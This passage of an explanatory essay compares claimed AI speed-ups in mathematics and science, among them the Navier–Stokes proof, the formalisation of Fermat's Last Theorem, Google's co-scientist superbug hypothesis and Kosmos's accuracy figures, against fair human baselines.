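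Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's manuscript and its Lean code. One lemma in the manuscript controls *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, but the corresponding Lean code requires *m* + 5. For another estimate, both the bound and the argument differ. The researchers accept that the theorem is correct and don't claim that the manuscript is wrong, but they argue that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review.

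Mathematicians also have to be able to follow the proof. Two weeks after the release, mathematicians told NPR that they believed it but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the manuscript doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Two experts, Lei and Ren, spent weeks writing a readable version of what the agents had found in under four days. Their version fills two papers and more than 280 pages, and they claim no original mathematics in it.

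People arguably wanted a solution to this problem mainly for the understanding it would bring. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters don't need the answer, since they already know well what their simulations can do. Tao (2026) feared that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. By that standard, the right measure is the time to an explanation that others can build on, which takes longer than a correct answer and has probably not been reached yet.

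### Translating proofs that people had already found

Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is easier to compare with human work because the AI started from an existing proof. Fermat wrote around 1637 that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Wiles proved it in 1995. The remaining task was to *formalise* the proof, which means rewriting it in enough detail for a program to check every step.

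Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days, largely autonomously, using 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The result is correct and new as a formal proof. But the theorem had already been known for three decades, so the 358 years people took to prove it should not be compared with Claude's 11 days.

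The proper human baseline is another formalisation project. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led one for Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* compares his five-year grant with Claude's 11 days, which gives a ratio of 166. Both projects have the same goal, but five years is how long the funding lasts, and Buzzard hadn't finished, so nobody knows how long his team would have needed.

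The two projects also formalised different proofs. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard explains that his was a modern proof, while Claude followed a 1995 account of the original argument. Wiles and others had already supplied the ideas, and a group at Columbia University had supplied the software, which splits a proof into a tree of smaller statements so that many agents can work at once. DAPLab (2026), the laboratory where part of that group works, credits this platform with making the proof possible. The 11 days don't include the time spent building the platform.

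Anthropic says the run used about six billion output tokens, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes. The comparison is rough because the companies used different models, but it is consistent with the idea that following a known proof takes much less searching than finding one.

The classification of finite simple groups is a far bigger example. It lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents directed by its staff had produced a computer-checked version of the proof in 24 days. The work also exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

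*A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (Gonthier et al., 2013) describes a project in which people took six years to formalise a single early part of the classification, originally a paper of about 255 pages. At that pace, 15,000 pages would take about 350 years. This overstates the gap, because Gonthier's team had to build much of the basic algebra first and worked with older tools. The claim "much faster than people at formalising known proofs" still holds up, because both outputs meet the same standard, acceptance by a proof checker, and no plausible correction would bring 350 years close to 24 days.

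### Two days against a decade of microbiology

The BBC article *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* (February 2025) reported that a Google system had solved in 48 hours a problem that took microbiologists a decade, a ratio of about 1,800 to 1.

The system was Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards an AI co-scientist*. A scientist gives it a research question. Some of its agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament of pairwise comparisons ranks them. Agents rework the best ones, and the process repeats.

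José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested the co-scientist on a question they had already answered but not yet published. They study pieces of DNA that sit in bacteria and spread by packing themselves into virus-like shells. These pieces can make the shell but not the tail needed to enter a new cell. A tail normally fits only certain bacteria, yet the same DNA turns up in very different species. The team had found that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different hosts. The co-scientist produced several hypotheses and ranked this one first.

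This was a good test in one respect, because the system couldn't look up the answer. But the team gave it a page of background and two earlier papers, including their own 2023 report on the discovery of this DNA family. That report's title already contains the finding that the family steals virus tails to spread. The system still had to work out that the family steals them from viruses of other species.

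Michael Le Page, who covered the test for *New Scientist* in March 2025, reported that the researchers had thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses in the same cell, before discovering that it also picks up tails outside the cell. The AI may have reached the answer partly because it didn't share that assumption. That would still be useful, since avoiding a wrong assumption can save a laboratory a lot of time. Penadés told Le Page that all the necessary information had been published in separate pieces, which the system had put together.

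The decade and the 48 hours therefore cover different work. The researchers spent part of the decade making the discovery that the AI received as background, and several more years doing experiments to prove the hypothesis. The AI did no experiments. Without the researchers' experiments, nobody would have known that the AI's first hypothesis was the right one.

Penadés told the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years, and that saving is worth measuring. The ratio of 1,800 compares the time taken to suggest a hypothesis with the time taken to complete a research programme. If, to use invented numbers, finding the idea took four of the ten years, a system that supplied it in two days would shorten the project to about six years, making it about 1.7 times as fast. The hypothesis was correct and new to the published literature, though the team already knew it.

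### Six months of research in a day

In November 2025, Edison Scientific, an American start-up, made the more general claim that its system, Kosmos, could do in a day what would take scientists six months.

Kosmos starts from a data set and a research goal and works in cycles for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In each cycle, some agents analyse the data while others search the literature. Kosmos adds their findings to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. At the end, it writes a report in which each statement links to a paper or a piece of code. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

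The six-month figure is Edison's average of estimates from scientists who tried the system. After seeing the results of their runs, they estimated how long the same work would have taken them. Nobody timed the work being done without the system, and such estimates can be badly wrong, as METR's study of software developers showed.

Mitchener and colleagues also made a calculation that doesn't depend on the scientists' impressions. They assumed 15 minutes for a person to read each paper and two hours for each of the roughly 166 data analyses in a run:

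$$1{,}500 \times 0.25 + 166 \times 2 = 707 \text{ hours}$$

At 40 hours a week, that is about four months. The two estimates agree fairly well, but the second is based on all the work Kosmos did, some of which a scientist might not have needed to do. If an expert could reach the same conclusions from 150 well-chosen papers, at an hour each, and 40 analyses, at two hours each, the total would be 230 hours, or less than six weeks. Edison warned that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and the second estimate counts the time a person would spend pursuing them as time saved.

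The estimate also leaves out the work of collecting the data, which the scientists had to supply. In many fields, collecting data takes longer than analyzing it.

Independent scientists checked 102 statements from Kosmos's reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy varied widely between kinds of statement. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
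|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was weakest at interpretation, where a discovery would normally appear. Nineteen statements are too few for a precise figure (95% confidence interval 36% to 77%), but a reader in 2025 had good reason to check every interpretation. The chance of an error also grows when a conclusion rests on several statements. If it needs five, and each is independently correct 79.4% of the time, all five are correct in only 32% of cases.

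The time ratio has to include checking, as it did for GDPval. Suppose a report contains 100 statements and a scientist needs an hour to check each one. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, while the 12-hour run plus the checking takes 112 hours, so the system is about nine times faster. Without the checking, it is about 87 times faster. Both ratios leave out the time needed to replace wrong statements and assume that the six-month estimate is correct.

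Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries. Three reproduce findings that people had already made, in preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos hadn't read during its run. These are the most useful for judging the system, because independent human work supports them. The other four, according to Mitchener and colleagues, are new contributions to the literature. No earlier human result supports these, so confirming them takes further research beyond the single day, including laboratory experiments where the finding concerns a biological mechanism.
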